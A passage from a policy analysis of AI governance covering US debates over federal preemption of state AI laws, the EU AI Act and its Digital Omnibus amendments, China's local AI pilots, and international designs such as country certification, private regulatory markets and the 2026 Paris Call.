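Colorado, by contrast, scaled back its AI Act of 2024. Unlike the frontier laws, the act required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC objected that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but legislators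 had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before the executive order. Because the original act never took effect, Colorado provides no evidence of whether such a law reduces discrimination or what it costs.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal law implicitly preempts a state law like Colorado's AI act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the act by then, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC replied to the proposal that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

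A court in Minnesota did rule, though on narrow grounds. The state banned AI "nudification", which adds realistic nudity to a picture, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect on August 1, arguing that it violated freedom of speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He also gave weight to the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualized images (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

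xAI has appealed, but a victory would not hand the matter to Washington. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a ruling that it forbids this ban would probably stop Congress from passing the same one.

### The bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving alone laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sorts state laws into three groups:

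| Treatment | State laws |
|---|---|
| "Federalize" | The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois |
| Preempt | California's duty to publish summaries of training data, and part of its law on marking AI-made images, audio and video |
| Preserve | Laws on deployment and use, and general laws on matters such as civil rights, privacy and product liability |

Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a rule and preempting it. Either way, a state could no longer change the rule. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the preemption clause could apply to all three frontier laws.

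In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that merely use AI and set rules for their own agencies' purchases.

Much of the bill follows state law. It uses the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, New York's 72-hour deadline and an independent audit like the one Illinois requires. The audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. The bill goes further than state law by also requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier, who would judge whether the plan is good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic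 risk. The verifier would report at least every six months. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill could close one gap but create another that only Congress could fill. Federal officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, while the preemption clause covers developers of any AI model. If better training methods made a model below the threshold dangerous, the federal rules would not apply to it, and a state could not require its developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

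State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers under the federal law. Trahan's office had defended a similar arrangement in June, saying it keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. The arrangement therefore protects the public better against a federal government that does nothing than against one that sues and settles for little.

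A Senate draft bill reported in September would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary that called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. The same day, three other members of Congress, from both parties, announced a separate plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

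Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. The Democratic majorities can then block full preemption of state AI laws, but Trump can veto a bill that sets only a federal minimum, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though a federal standard could still follow.

### What preemption does to experiments

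The proposals differ in how long they last and in whether states may set stricter or looser rules than the federal one. The table describes their effect on the matters a federal law covers.

| | Full preemption | Floor | Temporary freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state may try | Nothing | Only stricter rules | Nothing until the freeze ends |
| State trials already running | End | Continue if stricter | Stop, and may restart later |
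| What officials can learn | How one rule works over time | Whether stricter rules are worth their cost | How the federal rule works before states resume |
| Cost of differences between states | None | Remains above the floor | None until the freeze ends |
| Likely dispute | Which matters the law covers | Which state laws are stricter | Whether Congress will extend it |

The timing of a freeze matters a great deal. If the three-year preemption in the June draft had taken effect on January 1, 2027, California's frontier law would have been in force for only one year, and New York's would have started that day. The Illinois audit, due to begin in 2028, could not have begun until 2030. Congress would have stopped the comparison between state laws just as it was about to produce results. In Callander and Harstad's model, by contrast, the center harmonizes only after the units have finished their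 experiments.

The federal rules in the June draft would also have been an experiment, but without a comparison group. If serious incidents fell by a third after every developer began paying for audits, nobody could tell whether the audits or better models were responsible. Regulators would have learned even less from the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended the states' laws for ten years without testing a federal rule in their place.

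A floor keeps more of the experiment, but states can test only stricter rules. They could find out whether a 24-hour deadline is better than a 72-hour one, but not whether a week would do as well at lower cost. "Stricter" can also be hard to define. Suppose federal law requires reports of the most serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state requires reports of many more kinds of incident within 15 days. The state's law is stricter about what companies must report but looser about when. A court could keep the wider duty and discard the later deadline, but companies would not know until it ruled. Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide such cases as an open question.

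### What different rules cost

Both sides of the preemption debate make claims about the cost of following many states' laws but have few measurements of it. Supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills. In 2025, the White House pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures that passed that year, some of which concern state agencies' own use of AI.

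Cost estimates for privacy law are larger. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants a single federal privacy law, projected that fifty state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. This forecast covers a different kind of law and is based largely on estimates for California, so it is weak evidence of what AI developers have spent.

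The savings from preemption should be measured by the extra cost of following a second law once a company already follows the first. Suppose a safety plan costs a developer $2 million under California's law, and adapting it for New York costs another $100,000. A federal law with the same requirements would save the $100,000, but the developer would still spend the $2 million. Counting the whole $2.1 million as the cost of the patchwork of state laws would overstate the savings by a factor of 21. The Latham & Watkins forecast suggests that the extra cost of the frontier laws is low so far, apart from the Illinois audit, but it covers only three similar laws.

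Differences in wording could cost companies more as more states legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that states and countries still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover. Two states that both require an "incident" report may define the term differently, and a company then has to check each event against both definitions.

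The evidence of copying is better, because anyone can compare the texts. The three frontier laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Colorado's approach spread less well. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, and Texas legislators considered one before passing a much narrower law. States therefore chose among the available models before any of these laws had a record. Congress also borrowed New York's deadline for the FRONTIER Act, although that deadline does not apply until 2027. Copying this early spreads ideas that persuade legislators, but those ideas may not work in practice.

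Some state rules have national effects even if other states do not copy them. When a company publishes a safety plan for California, people in Ohio can read it too, and the same is true of the training-data summaries. Confidential incident reports do not have this effect, because they stay with the state that receives them. Several leading developers published safety plans voluntarily before California required them, so the existence of a plan does not prove that the law caused it.

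### Who pays for a state's rule

When a developer sells one model nationwide, customers in every state share the cost of complying with one state's rule. This is a good argument for a national law, since most of those customers cannot vote in that state. But they also share the benefit if the rule makes the model safer, and the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose a rule costs 100 in total, so the country should adopt it only if the total benefit exceeds 100. A state that considers only its own residents will adopt the rule if their share of the benefit exceeds their share of the cost.

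| State | Share of the cost | Share of the benefit | Adopts the rule if the total benefit exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state, safer model for everyone | 4% | 4% | 100 |
| Ordinary state, benefit mostly local | 4% | 50% | 8 |
| State where the developers are based | 40% | 12% | 333 |

The first state makes the right choice for the whole country even though it ignores everyone else. The second would adopt a rule worth only 20, because outsiders bear 96% of the cost. The third would reject a rule worth 300, because its own companies and workers bear so much of the cost.

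A floor set at the right level corrects the third state's mistake but not the second's. Full preemption can correct both if Congress chooses a good rule, but a weak rule would extend the third state's mistake to the whole country. Officials don't strictly follow this calculation. California was the first state to pass a frontier AI law, even though many of the leading developers are based there.

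### National rule or state authority

One argument for a national rule is that AI risks cross state lines. A model that helps someone attack a power grid can do so from any state, so a developer cannot make it safe in one state alone. The federal government also has information that states lack, including classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. The June draft would have raised the yearly budget of the federal center that tests AI models from $15 million to $100 million and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries. Few states could match that. One state's legislature can also impose costs on customers in every other state, and fifty legislatures can create unintended conflicts between their laws. Representative Scott Peters accordingly supported the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". A company that knows which rule applies can spend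 its money on safety work instead of on comparing statutes.

One argument for state authority is that states passed frontier laws while Congress passed none, and Congress then drew on those laws for its own bill. A state that makes a mistake can learn from its neighbors and correct it, whereas a mistake in a preemptive federal law affects everyone and leaves no other rule to compare it with. If only Congress can legislate, companies that want a weaker law have to persuade just one legislature. State attorneys general can also act when a federal administration would rather not. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in June that the draft would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling" while the technology was still changing fast. His group also objected to the July bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*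 (Americans for Responsible Innovation), partly because it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The two cases differ less on spillovers than on how Congress will behave. If Congress passes a strong rule and keeps it up to date, states add little on catastrophic risk beyond extra enforcement. If it passes a weak rule and then neglects it, preemption stops the states, the only governments likely to notice, from acting. Neither case gives much reason to preempt state laws whose effects are mostly local, such as those on hiring or companion chatbots.

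### One European law and many enforcers

The EU settled early a question that Americans are still debating. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies directly in every member state, and national governments generally cannot add stricter requirements for the AI systems it covers. There are exceptions, for example for laws that protect workers and for tighter limits on identifying people by their faces in public. On content, then, the act is closer to full preemption than to a floor. Enforcement is more divided:

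| Matter | Main enforcer |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | National authorities |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | National authorities |
| AI used by the EU's own institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

This roughly follows Oates's reasoning about spillovers. A general-purpose model is the same in all 27 countries, so 27 separate investigations of it would waste effort and might conflict. A Portuguese employer's hiring software mostly affects people who apply for jobs in Portugal. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so it has hardly any enforcement record yet.

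National authorities may reach different conclusions about the same product, and the act provides a way to settle this:

1. An authority finds that an AI system is dangerous or breaks the rules, and orders the company to fix or withdraw it.
2. If the company does not comply, the authority restricts the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
3. The others normally have three months to object. If nobody does, the restriction counts as justified and all of them have to act on it.
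4. If a member state or the Commission objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months.

A single authority can therefore start a restriction that spreads across the EU, but it cannot keep it in place if the Commission decides against it. The American states have no comparable procedure for their frontier laws and would have to rely on the courts or Congress.

Uneven enforcement is a larger risk in Europe than conflicting rules. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Spain created a new agency, Germany chose its telecommunications regulator, and Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing bodies. If the authorities publish comparable figures, governments could learn which arrangement works best. But the same hiring system could also be inspected closely in one country and not at all in another.

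**Regulatory sandboxes.** The act allows local experiments mainly through sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't be fined for breaking the act during the trial, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. National authorities report the results to the AI Office, which can share what they learn. A sandbox can show how to apply a rule or that the rule is impractical, but it can't test a different law, as an American state can. Because companies volunteer, those taking part may be unusually careful, which would make a rule look easier to follow than it is. China's pilots had a similar bias because their sites were unusually rich.

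### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the act before much of it had taken effect. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review (July 2026) in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Its main changes to dates and powers are these:

| Matter | Before | After | Does power move to the center? |
|---|---|---|---|
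| High-risk uses such as hiring | Duties from August 2026 | From December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from August 2027 | From August 2, 2028 | No |
| National sandboxes | Due by August 2026 | Due by August 2027 | No |
| "Nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the act | Banned from December 2, 2026 | Yes |
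| AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | Shared supervision | Mainly the AI Office | Yes |

The delays gave companies and national authorities more time, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Before the act passed, the Commission estimated that the act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Because of the delays, researchers cannot check that estimate against actual spending on compulsory compliance until 2028 at the earliest.

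The new supervision rule moves power from national authorities to the AI Office. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office can examine both together, which saves work and prevents the company from telling two regulators different things. National authorities keep some fields, including policing, border control and banking. But the largest developers increasingly sell finished products as well as models, so the AI Office's share of the work could grow each year without further changes to the law.

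The EU banned nudification apps for all 27 member countries, while in the United States, Minnesota passed its own ban. Minnesota's residents remain exposed to images that people make elsewhere, and this cross-border harm supports a common rule. But American victims in at least one state got some protection months before Europeans did under the AI Act.

### Local trials under central rules in China

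China's central government has kept control of the rules it considers most important. Binding rules from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, took effect for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, for synthetic images and voices in January 2023, and for public generative AI services in August 2023. A national rule on labeling AI-made content followed in 2025. None of these rules was chosen from among competing provincial laws.

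Local offices help carry out China's national AI rules. A company that offers its own generative model to the public has to submit it for a security review and register it with the national regulator. A company that builds an app on a registered model can usually register with the local office instead. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 105 apps built on approved models that year. Like the EU, China regulates models centrally and leaves more of their later uses to local officials. Its reasons differ from the EU's, since its review covers political content as well as safety.

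Chinese cities have more freedom over industrial policy and physical machines. In 2019 the science ministry began naming cities as pilot zones for AI, with a target of about 20 by 2023. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed general regulations on AI in 2022 to promote the industry. Shenzhen's regulations let companies test some low-risk products that have no national or local standard yet, if the products meet advanced international standards.

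Self-driving cars show what such a trial can contribute. Shenzhen's 2022 rules allowed highly automated cars on its roads and made the driver liable for accidents where the car is at fault, or the owner or operator if there is no driver. Whoever is liable can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Wuhan and Beijing brought in their own rules in 2025. Most of the harm from a bad rule stays on one city's roads, and other cities can compare accident records. A chatbot trial would be much harder to confine to Shenzhen, because people anywhere can copy and share what the chatbot writes.

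An American state and Shenzhen can therefore both write AI rules, but the state is more independent of national leaders. Colorado could keep a law that the president disliked until a court blocked it or Congress overrode it. Shenzhen legislates under special authority from the national legislature, and the party controls its leaders' careers. Shenzhen's experiments are safer for national leaders, who can stop them at any time, but are less likely to test something those leaders do not want. No Chinese city has passed a law that national leaders were trying to prevent, as California did.

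Central direction can also make localities too similar. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that officials always proposed the same few kinds of new projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province had to develop those industries. Local leaders had good reason to choose these industries, because the center had praised them and rewarded compliance, as Luo and colleagues found for industrial policy in general. The number of AI projects in China is therefore a poor guide to how many different ideas it is testing.

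### Spillovers or centralization creep

All three systems are too new to show which produces safer AI. Many of the rules have barely taken effect, so observers can't yet compare injuries, serious incidents or the quality of new products under them. They can see what governments enacted, who copied whom, which laws survived a lawsuit and which deadlines slipped. Even a year without a catastrophe would reveal little about whether a law works. If a state's law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of a year without one would rise only from 98% to 99%.

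Transfers of power are easier to judge. The main test is whether a transfer addresses a real cross-border harm that the units could not easily handle together.

| Change | Cross-border harm | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rules for frontier models (proposed) | Strong | Response to spillovers |
| Preempting California's training-data summaries (proposed) | Weak | Mainly a way to reduce companies' costs |
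| Executive order against state AI laws | Not required | Open attempt to centralize, using the threat to withhold grants |
| FTC's theory of implied preemption (proposed) | Not required | Closest to creep in the United States |
| AI Office's control of general-purpose models | Strong | Response to spillovers |
| AI Office's control of systems built on them | Mixed | Could become creep as companies sell more such systems |
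| China's national registration of generative models | Strong for some harms | Central control from the start |

The executive order was too public to count as creep, though conditional grants have gradually moved power in many federations. The FTC's proposal is a better example of creep because it would shift authority through an interpretation of existing law, without a vote in Congress. Other agencies could extend the same reasoning to one state law after another. It is still only a proposal, and a court could reject it.

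An expiry date can help keep a justified transfer of power from leading to gradual overcentralization, because the power returns to the states unless Congress votes again. Trahan's office defended the June draft's three-year limit by saying it would force Congress to stay engaged. The July bill's preemption section is narrower but has no expiry date, so the states would have to persuade Congress to give the power back.

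## International AI governance

Congress can override a state's AI law, and the European Commission can overrule a national regulator that restricts an AI system. No world body can do the same to a powerful country that objects. The UN General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, can each veto them. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and most treaties let them leave.

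Common international rules on AI can rest on consent, but a self-enforcing agreement lasts only while each member expects to gain by keeping it. Governments with large markets can also refuse products that break their rules, and those that control a scarce input can withhold it. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a handful of governments could cut off most of the supply. This power has limits. As Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot in January 2025 that rivaled leading American models on some benchmarks, despite American controls on the best chips. Chip controls also let the countries that hold the supply set terms for everyone else.

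### Four designs

The main proposals divide authority in different ways:

| Design | Fixed at the top | What varies or competes below | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central institution | Rules on the issues that countries hand over | National laws on everything else | The institution, as far as its members allow |
| Network of bodies | Very little beyond shared principles and technical standards | Forums, standards bodies and national laws | National governments |
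| Certification of countries | Minimum standards and the test for meeting them | National methods of regulation | Certified countries, through trade bans |
| Regulatory markets | Required outcomes and licenses for private regulators | Private regulators' methods and prices | Private regulators, under government supervision |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI have called for a central AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) weighs that idea against the history of trade, health and environmental agreements. A single body can be powerful. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization. Small countries can also more easily afford to send experts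 to one body than to ten. Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that strongly warm the climate, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to fix this.

Central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A body with many members may also have to settle for weak rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

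Even the WTO proved fragile. In December 2019 its appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A government that lost a case could then avoid a binding result by appealing to a body that was unable to rule.

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, consider a single institution premature and prefer a network. They describe how ideas can spread through such a network. Japan raised AI at the G7, a group of rich democracies, in 2016. The OECD, a larger group, turned that work into principles in 2019, which 44 countries adopted and which became a basis for a declaration by the G20, whose members include China and India. Technical standards spread in a similar way. A voluntary standard can gain legal force when a law refers to it, as the EU's AI Act does.

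Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings, welcome some duplication because it creates natural experiments in which some efforts succeed and others fail. But someone has to measure the results. Forty-four countries accepted a set of principles, for example, but that does not show that any company built a safer model. Kerry and colleagues also warn that conflicting national rules could start a race to the bottom or let companies pick the most convenient country.

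Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a stricter system, modeled partly on aviation:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for AI that could endanger public safety.
2. An International AI Organization certifies countries whose laws meet the standards and whose regulators can enforce them. It does not certify companies.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips.
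4. A country may have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate.

A familiar weakness of treaties is that every member would rather leave punishment to someone else. The fourth step addresses this by putting a member's own access at risk if it fails to punish violations. The standards set a minimum, and each government decides how to meet them. National regulators also deal with the companies directly, so an American developer would not have to reveal its secrets to foreign inspectors.

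Suppose a country's AI companies earn 10 a year from exports, and lax rules would save them 2. If certified countries buy more than 20% of those exports, being excluded from their markets would cost the companies more than lax rules save. Each new member raises that share for every country still outside. But a country whose AI companies export only 1 a year could lose at most 1, so the threat of exclusion alone would never make complying worthwhile. If a large market leaves, the share falls for all the others, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one such exit could set off more.

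A 2022 study found that most treaties failed to achieve their aims, but those on trade and finance tended to succeed. This finding has been cited as evidence that linking agreements to trade makes them work. However, countries gain directly from trade treaties, so the success of those treaties does not prove that adding trade penalties to a safety treaty would work as well.

Regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark describe in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would move the competition from governments to private regulators. For example, a government might set a maximum rate at which medical chatbots give dangerous advice, then license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the required outcome, and they could impose requirements or collect fines. In an earlier version,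 *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), regulators could also develop technology that directly controls some of a company's decisions. If several countries licensed the same regulator, a company could deal with one regulator instead of many.

The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be a partial American version. In both cases the company chooses its overseer, so overseers compete for companies that can leave, much as Delaware competes for incorporations. The outcome depends on whether the government can tell a good regulator from a lenient one.

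### Aviation safety audits

Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that aviation is among the technologies people trust most because governments held its makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Aviation is also the closest working example of a system for certifying countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and since 1999 has audited whether national regulators enforce them. ICAO cannot ground a plane, so other countries impose the penalties. The United States checks for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, airlines from its country usually cannot add flights to the United States.

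| Country | Finding | Penalty | Response | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | US downgrade, January 2014 | No new flights to the United States | Approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors | April 2015 |
| Thailand | ICAO audit in January 2015, public warning in June | Japan and South Korea blocked new flights | Created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines | October 2017 (by ICAO) |
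| Mexico | US downgrade, May 2021 | No new flights to the United States | Reformed its aviation laws | September 2023 |

In all three cases the government strengthened its regulator without an order from an international body. Airlines that could not grow had good reason to press for the change. The cases do not show how many accidents this prevented, because flying was becoming safer almost everywhere. The countries involved also had a lot to lose. The EU has banned nearly all airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 2006, but the country's oversight of them is still not up to standard.

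An enforcing country may have mixed motives. While Mexico's airlines could not add flights to the United States, American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. A ban on uncertified AI could similarly protect a country's own developers, and foreigners would then find it hard to tell whether the ban was a safety rule or a trade barrier.

A regulator in a country with a good reputation can also certify something unsafe. The American regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's employees, and other countries largely relied on its judgment. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed before the United States did. If ICAO's rules had required every member to accept the American certificate until ICAO withdrew it, those countries would have had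 to keep letting the plane fly.

AI would be harder to govern this way. An airport can turn away a plane, but people can copy a model's files and run them in another country. Trager and colleagues concede that software is difficult to control at a border. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell whether a company had used an uncertified model to design a car. Aviation regulators could also draw on decades of accident investigations when they wrote their standards, while no comparable record exists for the most advanced AI.

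### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a security usually chooses the agency and pays it. American financial rules used these ratings for decades, for example to limit which securities some funds could hold. These private agencies therefore had a public oversight role while competing for business from the companies they were supposed to judge.

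Credit rating agencies failed badly before the financial crisis of 2008. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of those later lost it. Long after the losses, Standard & Poor's and Moody's agreed to settle government claims over such ratings, for $1.375 billion in 2015 and almost $864 million in 2017 respectively.

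More competition did not improve credit ratings. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from the two largest credit rating agencies became more generous and worse at predicting default. This fits the view that agencies compete by pleasing issuers, although the study covers ratings of corporate debt, not the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis.

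A developer can benefit from shopping around for a regulator even if every regulator is honest. Suppose each private regulator has an independent 10% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. A developer that asks five of them to assess such a model and reports only the best result has a 41% chance of getting a pass. If it had to report all five results, it would usually have to disclose at least four failures, which would suggest that the model was unsafe.

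Overseers can report much more honestly when the firms they oversee don't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor. A common fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

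An international system could assign and pay private AI regulators in the same way. The regulators could still develop competing methods, but developers could no longer reward a lenient regulator by hiring it. This remedy works best for harms that someone can measure again. For example, a government can recheck how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But it cannot wait to see whether a regulator's customers cause a catastrophe, so it would have to judge the regulator's methods, which would remove much of the reason for regulating by outcomes.

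### The position in late 2026

Existing arrangements look most like a network. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives all governments the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can speak. Neither can order a country or company to do anything. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6, 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report the same day, warning that safeguards were falling behind what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before.

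In September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). France did not sign at first, but on November 9 it hosted a meeting that produced a separate declaration, the Paris Call. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The call is open to new signers, and counts differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) named six countries and ten companies, while French President Emmanuel Macron spoke two weeks later of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

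The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration on November 10, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The companies that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments and companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The declaration sets no deadline or common limit on risk, and it leaves safety standards to national authorities. The signers also agreed to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems, but they have yet to decide whether this requires a new mechanism for cooperation. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

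Publishing results in one format could still be useful, because yardstick competition needs a common measure. The Paris Call gives part of this work to the network of national AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can try different tests and compare what they find, but no country has given the network power to block a model.

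Local testing also finds problems that one central laboratory might miss. A brief from the UN panel recommends that countries test AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. As in Oates's argument for local choice, countries have information that a central body lacks, and they can share it without adopting the same law.

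On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a common framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries to implement them. He asked governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to press governments to complete it.

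At the same summit, two leaders proposed enforcing rules through conditions of sale. Macron wanted companies to accept the Paris Call's principles before they could sell their products. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said buyers should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could stop selling there if the condition cost too much. A developer would find it much harder to leave the EU, or a group of small countries that all imposed the same condition.

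Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). This would bring the United States and China into the discussion but could weaken commitments. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a race to the bottom on AI safety and said that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A company that pauses alone risks losing business to competitors that continue.

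### Forum shopping, gaps and capture

When governments have several bodies to choose from, they can take an issue to whichever is likely to give them the answer they want, a practice called forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues recount that rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialized agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Such moves have mostly served the powerful, but others have used them too. When a UN forum made little progress on landmines, campaigners and sympathetic governments went elsewhere and negotiated a ban on landmines, the Ottawa Treaty. The treaty moved ahead because its supporters did not need the consent of the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined.

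A single global body would close off many such escapes, including the useful ones. It would also give lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They add that many small bodies can also be captured, since the largest companies and countries can best afford to send people to every meeting.

Which danger is worse depends on how a mistake in one place affects other places. Suppose any body that sets AI safety standards has a 20% chance of choosing a badly flawed standard. The world could have one such body or five independent ones, each covering a different region.

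| | One global body | Five regional bodies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one region has a flawed standard | 20% | 67% |
| Every region has a flawed standard | 20% | 0.03% |

Five bodies are much worse than one when a dangerous model released in one region can harm every region, because the first row then matters most. Rules against releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons fit this case. When each region bears its own mistakes and can copy a neighbor that did better, the second row matters most, and one body is much worse. Methods of testing models in different languages are closer to this case. As with Bednar's safeguards, the 0.03% holds only if the bodies fail independently, which is unlikely if they all copied one draft or the same companies lobbied them.

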